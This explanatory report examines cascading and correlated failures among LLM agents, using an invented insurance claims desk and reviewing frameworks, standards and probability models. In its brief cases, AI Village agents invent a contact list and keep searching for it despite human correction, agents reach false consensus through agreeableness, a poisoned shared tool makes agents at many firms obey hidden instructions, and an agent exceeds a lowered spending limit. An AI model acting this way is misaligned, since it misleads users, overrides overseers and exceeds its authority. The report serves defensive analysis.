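# Can organisations prevent cascading and correlated failures among AI agents? The claims and the evidence

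## How systems of AI agents can fail together

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions) running in a software loop. On each pass, the model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a database or a payment system, and observes the result. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers once and stops. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents whose behaviour can depend on one another. Organisations have begun to use these systems for work that used to pass from one employee to another, such as handling insurance claims and customer queries.

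All AI agents make mistakes, and connecting them adds two problems. One agent can build on another's mistake, and agents built on the same model can all make the same mistake at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Standards bodies, regulators, consultancies and vendors nonetheless hold that an organisation can keep such systems from failing as a whole if it has the right controls, compliance and monitoring.

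### One claim, four agents

Suppose a customer files an insurance claim after a burst pipe floods their kitchen. At the insurer, an intake agent extracts the facts from the form. An assessment agent uses the policy to work out what the insurer owes. A checking agent reviews the assessment, and a payment agent sends either money or a letter of refusal. This is a multi-agent pipeline, in which one agent's output becomes another's input. The point where an agent passes on its output is called a handoff.

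A handoff can be a paragraph of free text or a fixed form. For a similar claims desk, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest a form with fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. Software can reject such a structured handoff when a field is empty or wrongly formatted, but it cannot tell from the format alone whether the policy number belongs to the right customer.

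The insurer Allianz runs a real system like this in Australia, for claims under 500 Australian dollars over food that spoils in a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven agents handle planning, data security, coverage, weather, fraud, payout and audit, and a person then makes the payment decision. That account reports large time savings but gives no error rate. The system was still running in March 2026, when Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reported that these claims took under a day to process, down from around seven days.

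The four-agent desk is a chain. Other arrangements can do the same work, and the arrangement determines which agents an error can reach. In one, a central orchestrator splits the claim into tasks, gives them to specialist agents and assembles the results. The specialists generally cannot see the whole claim, so a bad split affects them all. In another, agents exchange messages directly, with none in charge. In a third, agents never communicate. For example, three assessors might each read the claim alone, after which a simple program takes the majority answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) labels these three arrangements centralised, decentralised and independent, and adds a hybrid in which an orchestrator directs agents that also talk among themselves.

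It is hard to say how many organisations run anything like this. After consulting a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, Reid and colleagues concluded in mid-2026 that agents were rarely designed to coordinate. Where companies did arrange agents in stages, often only one agent was active at a time, and it received the whole original context. Coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel were an exception.

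### An error that travels

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a fault as a possible cause, an error as a deviation in the system's state, and a failure as a breach of what the service should deliver. The opportunity for controls to intervene is after an error occurs and before it leads to a failure.

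Suppose the intake agent swaps two digits of the policy number, and the result is a valid number that belongs to a stranger. The assessment agent opens the stranger's policy and calculates correctly from its terms. The checking agent compares the calculation with the same policy and finds no mistake. The payment agent sends the money to the bank account on file for that policy. Three of the four agents did their jobs properly, but the insurer has paid the wrong person, left its customer with nothing and probably disclosed private information.

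This is a cascading failure. The term has a formal definition in car electronics, a field that has dealt with the problem for longer. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as a failure in which an element fails from some root cause and then causes another element to fail.

### An error that every agent shares

Suppose next that the policy number is right. The policy says cover for water damage lapses once the home has been empty for 30 consecutive days, and the customer took four ten-day trips that year. All four agents run on the same model, which reads the clause as 30 days in total. Each agent works from the original claim and the policy wording, without relying on another agent's reading. The intake agent marks the claim as probably excluded, the assessment agent refuses it, and the checking agent also decides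 to refuse it. The payment agent consults the clause before writing the letter and finds the refusal correct.

The agents at the claims desk failed without passing an error from one to the other. ISO reserves the term common cause failure for this pattern, in which two or more elements fail directly from a single event or root cause. Its vocabulary gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and shuts down safely if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays under 5 °C and the comparison detects nothing. The checking agent corresponds to the second sensor, so it can miss an error that both agents make.

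An organisation can tell the two patterns apart by correcting the first agent's output by hand and running the claim again. This corrects every later result in the case of the swapped digits, but in the case of the misread clause the other three agents still refuse the claim.

They also differ in how many claims they spoil. The swapped digits spoil one, while the misreading spoils every claim from a customer who travels often, for as long as the model stays in place. Human assessors would be unlikely to all misread the clause in the same way. The shared cause can also be a common prompt, an out-of-date price list or an outage at the model's provider, any of which can affect every agent on the desk at once. Correlated failure is the broader term for components failing together more often than they would by chance, usually because they share a cause.

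The two patterns combine easily. Suppose only the assessment and checking agents read the policy wording, while the payment agent acts on a single field, "covered: yes or no". If a common cause makes the first two agents misread a clause in the same way, the check fails and the error cascades to the payment agent, which refuses the claim without having seen the clause. The cascade can also come first, since ISO notes that a cascading failure can be a root cause of a common cause failure. For example, if the intake agent writes the wrong policy number into the customer's permanent record, every agent that later opens the record, for a renewal or a complaint, goes wrong for the same reason.

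### Why the remedies differ

A check between stages can stop a cascade if it uses information that the error has not already contaminated. In the swapped-digits case, ordinary software could stop the error at the first handoff by comparing the name on the claim with the name on the policy. Redoing the arithmetic would not catch it, because the figures would still come from the stranger's policy. According to Wang and colleagues, the central difficulty of verification is that the verifier often shares the worker's information. Still, usable evidence often seems to be available. In 72% of the 95 failed runs they studied, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. A language model annotated the runs under a written protocol, so the figure depends partly on its judgement.

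More checks by the same model add little protection against the misread clause, because three separate assessors on one model would all vote for refusal. A check helps when the checker differs in some relevant way from the agent it checks. The checker could be a rule in ordinary code that counts consecutive days, a person who knows the clause, or another model. Another model may not differ enough, however. Reid and colleagues point out that models from different makers often share training data, basic design and training methods, so a model monoculture (many agents built on the same or similar models) can persist under different brand names.

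Mixing different models does not stop a cascade, either. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, an OpenAI model invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, then created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The mix of models may have reduced the error's effect, but the error still spread among the agents.

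Agents that discuss a case can also talk one another into a mistake. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and in a group this can lead the models to side with what others have already said. The result is false consensus, in which several agents agree on a wrong answer and reinforce it. A monoculture can produce the same agreement without discussion, because the agents share a weakness in their design. Hiding the agents' first answers from one another reduces group influence but does not correct a misreading they all share.

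### Resilience, compliance and monitoring

In a systemic failure, the whole system stops performing its function because of a cascade, a common cause or both. One misdirected payment is a failure, but the claims desk still works. Wrongly refusing every frequent traveller for a month would come much closer to systemic failure.

Resilience is the ability to keep working, contain damage and recover when parts fail. A resilient desk might hold each payment for a day so that staff can reverse it, and switch to human assessors when the model is down. These goals can conflict. Wang and colleagues observe that stopping may preserve safety but prevent the task from being completed. For example, a desk that halts on every doubtful claim avoids paying strangers but also pays few customers.

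Compliance means meeting the requirements of a law, a standard or a framework. A company can meet some of these through documentation alone. Structural compliance means building the required controls into how the organisation and its systems work, such as a named manager with authority to halt operations, logs of every handoff, a limit on how much a payment agent can pay, and a human override. These controls can still be ineffective. A reviewer who approves 400 claims an hour satisfies a rule that requires human review, but spends only nine seconds on each claim.

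Monitoring means having software, another model or people watch agents' messages, actions or outputs to detect and stop failures. A failure can be detected without being stopped. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something flagged a deviation 31% of the time, but no response removed the faulty state. Their sample contained only failed runs, so it would exclude any run that monitoring had rescued.

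Reid and colleagues classify controls by their place in this sequence. Prevention controls act before a failure, recovery controls limit it once it has begun, and assurance activities test whether the other controls work as their owners think.

### Three questions that need different evidence

Discussions of agent safety often merge three questions: whether failures spread among agents, whether a given technical control reduces the spread, and whether an organisation's compliance with a framework reduces it. Answering yes to one does not answer the next. For example, a name-matching check may work perfectly in a laboratory, but the framework a company follows may not require one, or may require only a document describing one.

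Fault injection, which means deliberately introducing an error to see whether the system contains it, passes it on or amplifies it, provides the most direct evidence of how errors spread. An experimenter could take 1,000 old insurance claims, swap two digits in each policy number and count the wrong payments. They would compare the results with those for the same claims with correct numbers, running each version several times because a model's output can vary between runs. For shared errors, the baseline is the overlap expected if the agents' errors were independent. If two agents each misjudge 10 claims in 100, that overlap is about 1 in 100. Finding both wrong on 8 would suggest a common cause, though some of the overlap might come from claims so confusing that any reader would misjudge them. Neither test shows how often failures spread in daily business. Measuring that rate requires counting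 all the claims handled, including those where nothing went wrong.

A test of whether a control works should keep everything else the same. Kim and colleagues provide a good example of this design. Across 260 configurations on six sets of test tasks, they kept prompts, tools and computing budgets identical and varied only the coordination structure and the language model. Computing budgets need to match because a checking agent uses extra computation, and a single agent given the same extra computation might have improved just as much. A check that rejects every claim would stop every cascade, so a fair test also counts the sound claims that the control blocks.

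Compliance is the hardest of the three to test because it requires comparing organisations or their deployments. Those that have adopted the framework would be compared with similar ones that have not, or with themselves before adoption. Careful firms may be the first to adopt, which would make the framework look more effective than it is. Firms with good logs also discover more of their own failures, which would make it look less effective.

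Comparing raw counts of incidents at compliant and other firms is misleading because the groups may run different numbers of deployments. If compliant firms had 6 serious failures in 200 deployments and other firms had 30 in 3,000, the compliant firms would have fewer failures but a higher failure rate, 3% against 1%. Small samples are little help when failures are rare. If 100 deployments ran for a year without a failure, the true yearly rate could still be nearly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A study would need roughly 2,300 deployments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that compliance halves the yearly failure rate from 2% to 1%. That estimate holds only if deployments fail independently, and deployments that share a model may not.

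The available records fall well short of what is needed to estimate failure rates. Reid and colleagues describe real-world data on agent failures as scarce and skewed towards dramatic public cases, because companies have reputational reasons not to disclose the failures they catch internally. Incident registers also leave out deployments that ran without trouble, so the total number of deployments has to come from another source.

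## What standards, regulators and vendors say organisations can achieve

Vendors, standards bodies and consultants make claims about prevention despite the thin records, and the claims vary a good deal in strength.

Standards bodies, regulators and vendors make three kinds of claim. The first is that organisations can prevent these failures outright. On its product page *OWASP ASI08*, the security vendor PointGuard AI offers circuit breakers, kill switches and short-lived credentials so that a single fault "cannot trigger chain reactions across agents and tools". The second is only that failures will be rarer or do less harm. Palo Alto Networks, which also sells protection for agents, says in a guide to the same risks that "eliminating risk is unrealistic for autonomous systems". The third is that an organisation should be able to show who is responsible for its agents, what the agents did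 and how staff would stop them. Claims of this third kind don't address how often failures happen.

One cascade at a customer with the product properly switched on would refute PointGuard AI's promise. Testing the milder claim would require comparing similar systems with and without the controls. An auditor can confirm a process claim from records and interviews without learning whether the agents pay the right people. This becomes a problem when a firm passes that kind of audit and presents the result as evidence that it prevents failures.

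### How far one organisation's controls reach

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the most detailed public treatment of the subject, Gradient Institute's August 2026 report (Reid and colleagues). The department's page introducing the report calls it "a world-first systematic technical framework", but Reid and colleagues make a moderate, heavily hedged claim. They say they do not prescribe specific controls but offer a selection that "could in principle address" each failure. The deploying organisation has to choose among them by weighing cost against possible harm.

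Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the least governance shared by any two agents that interact. Under singular governance, one organisation runs all the agents, sets their permissions and can halt the whole system. The four-agent claims desk is in this tier, so the insurer can apply every control itself.

However, it belongs in this tier only if a human customer files the claim. If the customer uses a personal agent or an AI browser instead, the system includes an agent that the insurer does not control. The authors warn that organisations may misclassify such systems as their own closed systems. They place Allianz's claims agents, known as Nemo, in the next tier up because customers or their AI browsers reach those agents under the insurer's terms of use.

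That next tier is federated governance, in which several organisations accept shared rules, either by agreement or because a platform sets them. Suppose the insurer's desk orders repairs from a builder's scheduling agent. A structured handoff still helps, but one company might use "deadline" for the day work starts and the other for the day it finishes, and a format check would not detect the difference. The insurer cannot read the builder's logs, test the builder's agent, or cancel on its own an order that the builder has begun to act on. Reid and colleagues therefore divide the controls. Each company governs its own agents, the agreement defines terms and requires members to test together, and the shared infrastructure enforces message formats and cooling-off periods.

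Their example of a purchase shows how the boundary makes mistakes harder to correct. A buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 midway through the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Although the mistake lay in the buyer's own permission system, the practical remedy is now the marketplace's dispute process, which runs at human speed.

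In open environments, no authority binds the agents. Reid and colleagues imagine a community-run server that supplies tools to agents at many companies. An attacker tampers with one tool so that its replies carry hidden instructions, and within hours agents at dozens of unconnected companies are following them. Even a company that has vetted its own agents thoroughly can be affected, because they depend on a tool it does not own. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as untrusted, and they call the controls from the other tiers necessary but not sufficient here. Stopping such a cascade would require a halt across platforms. No single operator can order one, no standards body has put together the components it would need, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for triggering it.

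Much of this last tier is a forecast. The authors say they are exploring what could happen, and that nobody has yet observed agents capturing or writing the infrastructure they depend on at scale. The loss of reach is less speculative, since it follows from who owns what. It is also hard to reconcile with a common vendor position. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* tells customers that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". That may be a sensible rule for assigning liability, but it doesn't give the deployer any power over someone else's agent.

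### Six controls for cascades, and the support for them

Reid and colleagues attribute cascades inside a single organisation to three conditions: agents pass each other free text, they share a model, and none of them checks the result against the overall task. They propose six controls. They cite an experiment by A. Barrak (2025) on a pipeline of a planner, an executor and a critic to support structured handoffs, and an Anthropic engineering blog to support the advice to avoid agents where possible.

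| Control | What it could mean at the claims desk | Source cited for the control |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed workflow where an agent is unnecessary | Ordinary code moves each claim through set steps | Anthropic's catalogue of design patterns |
| Verify the final output against the original task | Compare the payment with the customer's claim as filed | None |
| Diversify models | Run the checking agent on a different model | None |
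| Structure the handoffs | Require a policy number, date and amount in fixed fields | Barrak's experiment |
| Look for anomalies in intermediate outputs | Flag an amount far outside the usual range | None |
| Roll back to the last good state | Restore the claim as it stood before the error | None |

"None" in the last column means that the recommendation rests on the authors' reasoning. They give no figure for how much any of the six controls reduces cascades. A control marked "None" may still be useful, as a name check would catch the swapped policy number.

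The measurements they do cite mostly show the size of the problem. In Barrak's pipeline, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. Another cited study, by Cemri and colleagues, attributed roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents. Both findings bear on whether errors spread, but they don't show what a rollback or a second model would achieve.

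The authors endorse structured handoffs most strongly, calling them "among the highest-impact cascade-prevention moves available". This ranking implies a comparison with other controls, which they do not present. Besides Barrak's experiment, they quote GitHub's engineers, who attribute such failures to "missing structure, not model capability". The engineers' view is an opinion based on experience, and it may well be right.

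They also make the case with an invented example, in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in plain text, and the booking agent treats the traveller as an executive leaving from head office. It books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would have been empty, and the booking agent would have stopped to ask. The form works here because information was missing, whereas in the claims desk's cascade every field was filled in and one was wrong.

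Reid and colleagues support their advice on false consensus a little better. They cite research on how often models share errors and how readily models conform, and they take three prompting techniques from a study of conformity: adding a dissenting agent, condensing the discussion so that the majority's answer appears less often, and asking each agent to reconsider. They cite no source for blind voting, in which agents answer before seeing one another's views, although the reasoning is easy to follow.

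Some of their other proposals would produce the missing evidence. They suggest planting known errors in human reviewers' queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest injecting faults into the handoffs, memory and tools of the assembled system. They admit that the methods for such tests are immature. The possible states of a system multiply with each added agent, and every test needs many repetitions. They say that testers simplify to keep costs down, which leaves a wide gap between what is tested and what happens in deployment.

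Governance may reduce cascades partly by limiting the use of agents, rather than by making them safer. According to Reid and colleagues, many agent projects never get past the experimental phase because risk assessors will not approve behaviour that they cannot characterise. Others get approval only after their builders have narrowed the task. A cautious company could therefore have few cascades because it runs few agents, or simple ones. That would be real prevention, but the company would lose the work those agents might have done. Anyone comparing companies would need to separate this effect from that of the controls themselves.

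### OWASP's ten guidelines

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of software security risks. On 9 December 2025 it published a list for AI agents (OWASP, 2025), which includes an entry on cascading failures, numbered ASI08. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a vendor's lesson on the entry, explains that ASI08 covers how a fault spreads across agents and tools, whatever the fault's origin. A separate entry covers insecure messages between agents.

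The software developer Will Velida quotes the entry's ten guidelines in a blog post and tries them on a side project. Five concern containment: assuming that models, tools and data sources will fail, isolating agents from one another, issuing credentials that expire after a task, having an independent policy engine check plans before agents execute them, and setting quotas and circuit breakers. Three concern monitoring: reviewing high-risk outputs before they move downstream, throttling activity when anomalies appear, and comparing decisions with a baseline to catch slow drift. The other two cover replaying the past week's actions in an isolated copy of the system before loosening any policy, and keeping tamper-evident logs.

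Most of this is instruction and makes no promise about results, but the guideline on credentials does. *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* (Velida) reproduces its wording, which is that expiring credentials and a policy check on each high-impact action together ensure that a compromised or drifting agent "cannot trigger chain reactions across other agents or systems". PointGuard AI makes nearly the same promise in nearly the same words. The claim is too strong as a general statement. The intake agent that swapped two digits held exactly the credentials it needed, and the payment agent made a kind of payment it was allowed to make. Only a policy rule that happened to compare the names would have stopped the payment.

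An earlier draft of the entry, Henderson and Nagpal's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, proposed that a second agent approve critical decisions, and said this would intercept a single faulty output before it could spread. The published guidelines mention checkpoints, governance agents and human review, but less specifically. Neither version addresses the case where the second agent misreads something in the same way as the first. The first guideline covers one shared cause of failure, a model outage, but none of the ten includes finding out which agents run on the same model. A desk could follow all ten and keep refusing every frequent traveller, unless a human reviewer who knew the clause happened to see the refusals.

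OWASP draws on the judgement of more than 100 experts and practitioners. At the launch, it said that "these are not theoretical risks". For some entries it named an incident, such as an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini or the failure of a coding agent at the software company Replit. For cascading failures, it wrote only that false signals had cascaded through automated pipelines, and it didn't say whose pipelines they were.

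Velida's project, a chat agent for personal health data, offers a rare look at what adoption involves. It is a single agent that depends on a model provider, a gateway and a database. In Velida's example, the database is overloaded, and without controls the agent might make 50 tool calls and spend about $2 before the user gives up and tries again. With limited retries and a circuit breaker, which stops calls to a service once too many of them fail (10% within 30 seconds in Velida's setup), the same episode costs about a cent. These figures are estimates for an imagined episode, but the mechanism is ordinary engineering.

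Velida notes that engineers of distributed systems have long dealt with faults that spread, which is why they developed circuit breakers. This is more accurate than the vendor Adversa AI's claim that errors in traditional software typically stay local. But a circuit breaker reacts to failed calls. When the assessment agent opens a stranger's policy, the call succeeds and the data is valid, so the breaker does not trip.

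Velida also acknowledges that the project has no separate policy engine, automatic check on outputs, drift alerts, replay or tamper-evident logs. These gaps are reasonable for a hobby project, though Velida notes that a system in which agents invoke other agents would need the policy engine. But a company could describe a similarly partial set of controls as following OWASP's guidelines, and a customer could not easily tell how much of the list it covered.

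### Standards and laws that start from the single system

OWASP's list is voluntary, and companies that want a certificate or face a regulator mostly deal with other documents. ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to manage its AI. Auditors can certify a company against it. The certificate supports only a claim about process, because the standard sets no limit on how often an agent may fail. The standard also does not deal specifically with agents that pass work to one another. A company could include these handoffs in its risk assessment, but it could also be certified without doing so.

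The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in the same year. This voluntary guidance has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and was written before companies began chaining agents together. It can still be useful here. Reid and colleagues, for example, cite NIST's companion playbook when they recommend injecting faults at handoffs. NIST also opened a standards initiative for AI agents in early 2026, but companies can comply only with the standards it eventually produces.

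AIUC-1 was written for agents, and companies can seek certification against it. Reid and colleagues say it requires a record of the full chain of agents' actions. They also draw on it for limiting agents' permissions, confining their messages to monitored channels and reviewing what they send. It therefore covers some interactions between agents, at least within one company. To describe a trusted log that several organisations could share, Reid and colleagues had to extend an idea that AIUC-1 discusses only for different parties inside a single organisation.

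Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Reid and colleagues classify both it and OWASP's list as guidance for single agents, which understates the scope of both. They also use the Singapore framework for controls on how agents interact, such as tagging each piece of data with its origin and keeping the tag through every handoff, so that investigators can trace a bad instruction to its source. This helps to end a cascade and explain it afterwards, but it would not have prevented the first wrong payment.

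The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty of resilience. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. The article lists redundancy, such as backup plans, as one way to achieve this. For systems that keep learning in use, it also calls for limits on feedback loops in which biased outputs become later inputs. This wording can cover agents that affect one another, although the Act regulates one system at a time. The phrase "as resilient as possible" does not set a failure rate. A second copy of the same model might count as redundancy, but it would help only with a hardware fault, not with a misreading that both copies share.

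The article also applies more narrowly than its wording suggests. It mainly binds the provider, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, and only for uses that the Act classes as high-risk. In insurance, the Act lists only risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so a desk that settles claims for burst pipes would probably not be covered. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

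The focus on single systems matters because testing tends to have the same focus. When Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources introduced Gradient Institute's earlier report in 2025, it warned that traditional testing of single agents does not capture shared blind spots, groupthink or cascading breakdowns in communication. A company could test each of its four claims agents thoroughly, document the results and satisfy an auditor who looks at the agents one by one, without ever testing the claims desk as a whole.

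### The argument for structural compliance

*The Structural Compliance Thesis*, an undated web page that ends by inviting readers to book a scoping conversation, argues that companies should focus on organisational design rather than the wording of these texts. It uses the EU AI Act as its example. In plain terms, it argues, the Act requires companies that use AI to know what their systems are doing, ensure that a human can override them, record why decisions were made, and keep all of this under review. The page treats these as matters of organisational design, but says most compliance work begins with interpreting the regulation and writing policies, because that is the work leaders understand and fund.

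On this account, compliance programmes rest on three assumptions that are false in practice. The first is that someone clearly has authority over decisions made with AI, when often everyone assumes that somebody else is checking. The second is that knowledge stays where the company filed it, when it moves into vendors' platforms that the company cannot audit or export from. The third is that staff carry out a policy as the board intended. At the claims desk, for example, the board might decide that a senior assessor reviews every refusal. A manager with a long queue takes "review" to mean a glance at the summary, and the team adds a button that approves a whole page at once. Nobody has acted in bad faith, and the written policy still looks excellent, but it no longer describes how refusals are reviewed.

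This account of how oversight decays is plausible, and parts of Reid and colleagues' list fit it well. They want a named owner for every agent, a limit on each reviewer's workload, and reviewers with the authority to stop an agent or revoke its access to tools. They argue that people who can approve an action but cannot interrupt it are not really overseeing anything. Someone has to grant reviewers that authority, because software cannot supply it.

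The argument is weaker as a general theory. No survey or case supports its central factual claim, that in most companies nobody in particular oversees decisions made with AI. Its claim that none of the Act's demands is a technology problem is also hard to accept for AI agents, because clear lines of authority do not solve the problem of finding out what a pipeline did. That can mean piecing together reasoning scattered across several agents' records, and Reid and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it acts on.

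The argument also omits agents that interact, or that misread things in the same way because they share a model. In the federated and open tiers, the failing part may belong to another company, or to no one the insurer can identify. Structural compliance is therefore at best a theory about systems that a single organisation controls.

Several findings would seriously weaken it even there. One would be that insurers with nothing beyond good paperwork had no more failures per deployment than insurers that had rebuilt their lines of authority, with similar agents doing similar work. Another would be that a simple technical check, such as name matching, cut wrong payments just as much in badly organised companies as in well organised ones. That would suggest that the check caused the reduction and the structure mattered little.

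Unless people agree beforehand on a measurable definition of the structure, a defender of the thesis could always reply that the companies that failed had never truly built it. Possible measures from Reid and colleagues include the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, how accurately staff can reconstruct a finished workflow, and how long they take to understand it. If companies that scored well on these measures still had as many cascades as other companies, the thesis would be wrong about what prevents cascades.

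## What theory predicts about chains, shared faults and checks

The guidelines and standards recommend controls without estimating how much any of them would reduce failures. Four small mathematical models give a rough idea of how large the reduction is and what assumptions it depends on. The models leave out how people respond to a new safeguard, which sociologists and engineers who study industrial accidents have long disagreed about.

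### A chain with no checks

Suppose a pipeline has n agents, and each gets its own step right with probability p when its input is correct. Suppose also that errors at different steps are independent, that no agent repairs an earlier agent's error, and that a single error spoils the result. The pipeline then succeeds only if every step succeeds, which happens with probability pⁿ. If five agents are each right 95% of the time, the pipeline is right about 77% of the time. For the pipeline to be right 95% of the time, each agent would have to be right about 99% of the time.

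A single agent that did all five steps, with the same chance of error at each, would also succeed 77% of the time, so splitting the work among agents does harm only if the handoffs add errors of their own. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives a general reason to expect that they often will. The receiving agent sees only a message, not everything the sender saw, and the message cannot hold more information about the sender's result than the sender had. Unless the receiver has a tool or a source of information that the sender lacked, a handoff can at best preserve that information. In Banu's illustration, a bug fix takes three steps of 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). One agent uses 300 tokens, while three agents use 390, because each of the two handoffs takes 25 tokens to send and another 20 for the receiver to reconstruct missing context.

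Real agents do not make independent errors, and in a plain chain this raises the success rate. If the same confusing claims mislead every agent, the errors are concentrated on those claims and fewer claims are affected overall. In the extreme case, all five agents err on exactly the same 5% of claims, and the chain succeeds 95% of the time. Shared weaknesses are harmful when the design relies on one agent to catch another's mistakes.

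Real agents can repair errors as well as pass them on. Suppose an agent that receives wrong input corrects it one time in five. If x is the probability that the work is correct before a step, the probability after the step is 0.95x + 0.2(1 − x). A chain of five agents then succeeds 85% of the time instead of 77%. The difference is far larger for a chain of 20, which succeeds 80% of the time with repair and 36% without it. Beyond that length, extra agents hardly lower the success rate with repair, because repairs balance new errors.

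A repair rate of one in five may be too high, since later agents in Barrak's pipeline corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. An agent also needs evidence of an error to repair it, and a payment agent that sees only a stranger's policy and a correct calculation has none.

### A ceiling on the failure ratio

If n agents work side by side on separate parts of a job, each gets its part wrong with probability p, and any wrong part makes the job fail, then with independent errors the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most np, because adding up the agents' error probabilities counts a job with several wrong parts several times. The group therefore fails at most n times as often as a single agent gets its own part wrong.

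Banu proves this bound and a second one for groups with a central reviewer. If the reviewer detects a share d of the errors, the ratio is at most n(1 − d). For example, three coding agents that each err 10% of the time produce a faulty release 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times the single-agent rate. A reviewer who catches half of the errors lowers this to about 14.3%, or 1.43 times.

Banu assumes that errors are independent, but the ceiling of n holds even if they aren't, because the sum of the agents' separate chances of error is an upper limit however their errors overlap. A group could exceed it only if its members made more mistakes together than alone, for instance because one agent persuaded another to accept a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues measured an amplification factor of 17.2 for independent agents, but this is a different quantity, averaged over varied tasks, and Banu warns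 against using it in the formula.

### A check that shares a blind spot

The chain succeeds more often if a check follows each step. If a step goes wrong with probability e, the check catches a share d of errors, and someone corrects every error caught, then each step passes on a new error with probability e(1 − d). A chain of n steps therefore succeeds with probability (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ. With e = 0.05 and d = 0.6, each step passes on a new error 2% of the time, and a five-step chain succeeds with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. The checks reduce failures from 23 to 10 in every 100 runs.

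That result depends on the checker being able to detect the errors. If half of them come from a weakness that the checker shares, such as the misreading of the 30-day clause, it catches none of those and 60% of the rest. Then d falls to 0.3 and success falls to 0.965⁵, or 0.84, which leaves 16 failures in 100 even though the checks cost the same.

A natural response is to check again. Assume, generously, that each repeated check has a fresh 60% chance of catching any error outside the blind spot. Two checks per stage raise d to 0.42 and success to 0.86. Endless checks raise d only to 0.5 and success to 0.88, which is still worse than one check without the blind spot. The gap widens as the chain gets longer:

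| Probability of success | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| One check per stage, half the errors in its blind spot | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Endless checks per stage, all with that blind spot | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| One check per stage, no shared blind spot | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The formula omits false alarms, which build up along a chain as errors do. If each check wrongly stops 5% of sound claims, five checks will stop 23% of them at least once. Staff then have to release those claims by hand, and may get into the habit of releasing everything.

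The value of d also depends on the mix of errors a check faces. The name check might catch nearly every wrong policy number but no misread clauses, and its d is an average over all the errors the desk makes. If the insurer improves the intake agent so that it rarely swaps digits, d falls even though the name check works as well as before. A catch rate that a vendor measured on one mix of errors may therefore not hold for a customer with a different mix.

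### Three votes and one shared cause

Some designs replace checks with a majority vote, for example among three assessors who each answer "covered" or "not covered". If each assessor is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.001. The majority is therefore wrong on 2.8% of claims, compared with 10% for a single assessor.

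Engineers who design redundant safety equipment do not trust this calculation, because components that look separate often fail together. Their most common correction is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define β as the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. The model treats the remaining failures as independent and assumes that the shared cause disables every component at once.

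Suppose half of each assessor's errors are shared, so that β is 0.5. In 5% of claims, all three assessors are wrong together. In the remaining claims, each is independently wrong about 5% of the time, which produces a wrong majority in about 0.7% of cases. The total is about 5.7%, twice the figure for independent assessors. Adding assessors reduces only the 0.7%. Five assessors would still reach a wrong majority 5.1% of the time, and no number of assessors could bring the total below 5%. Rausand and Lundteigen make the same point about safety equipment, where the common-cause term stays the same however the system counts the votes.

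A β of 0.5, or 50%, is illustrative and high by industrial standards. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives values between 0.5% and 5% for signal-processing units, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and devices such as shut-off valves. On an older checklist, equipment with the worst possible mark on every item gets a β of only 30%. With a β of 10%, the three assessors would be wrong in 3.3% of claims, hardly more than if they were independent.

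A small β matters much more when each voter is rarely wrong. If each voter is wrong once in 1,000 claims, three independent voters produce about 3 wrong majorities per million claims. With a β of 5%, they produce about 53. So even if better models make fewer errors of every kind, shared errors will make up a growing share of the errors that get past a vote.

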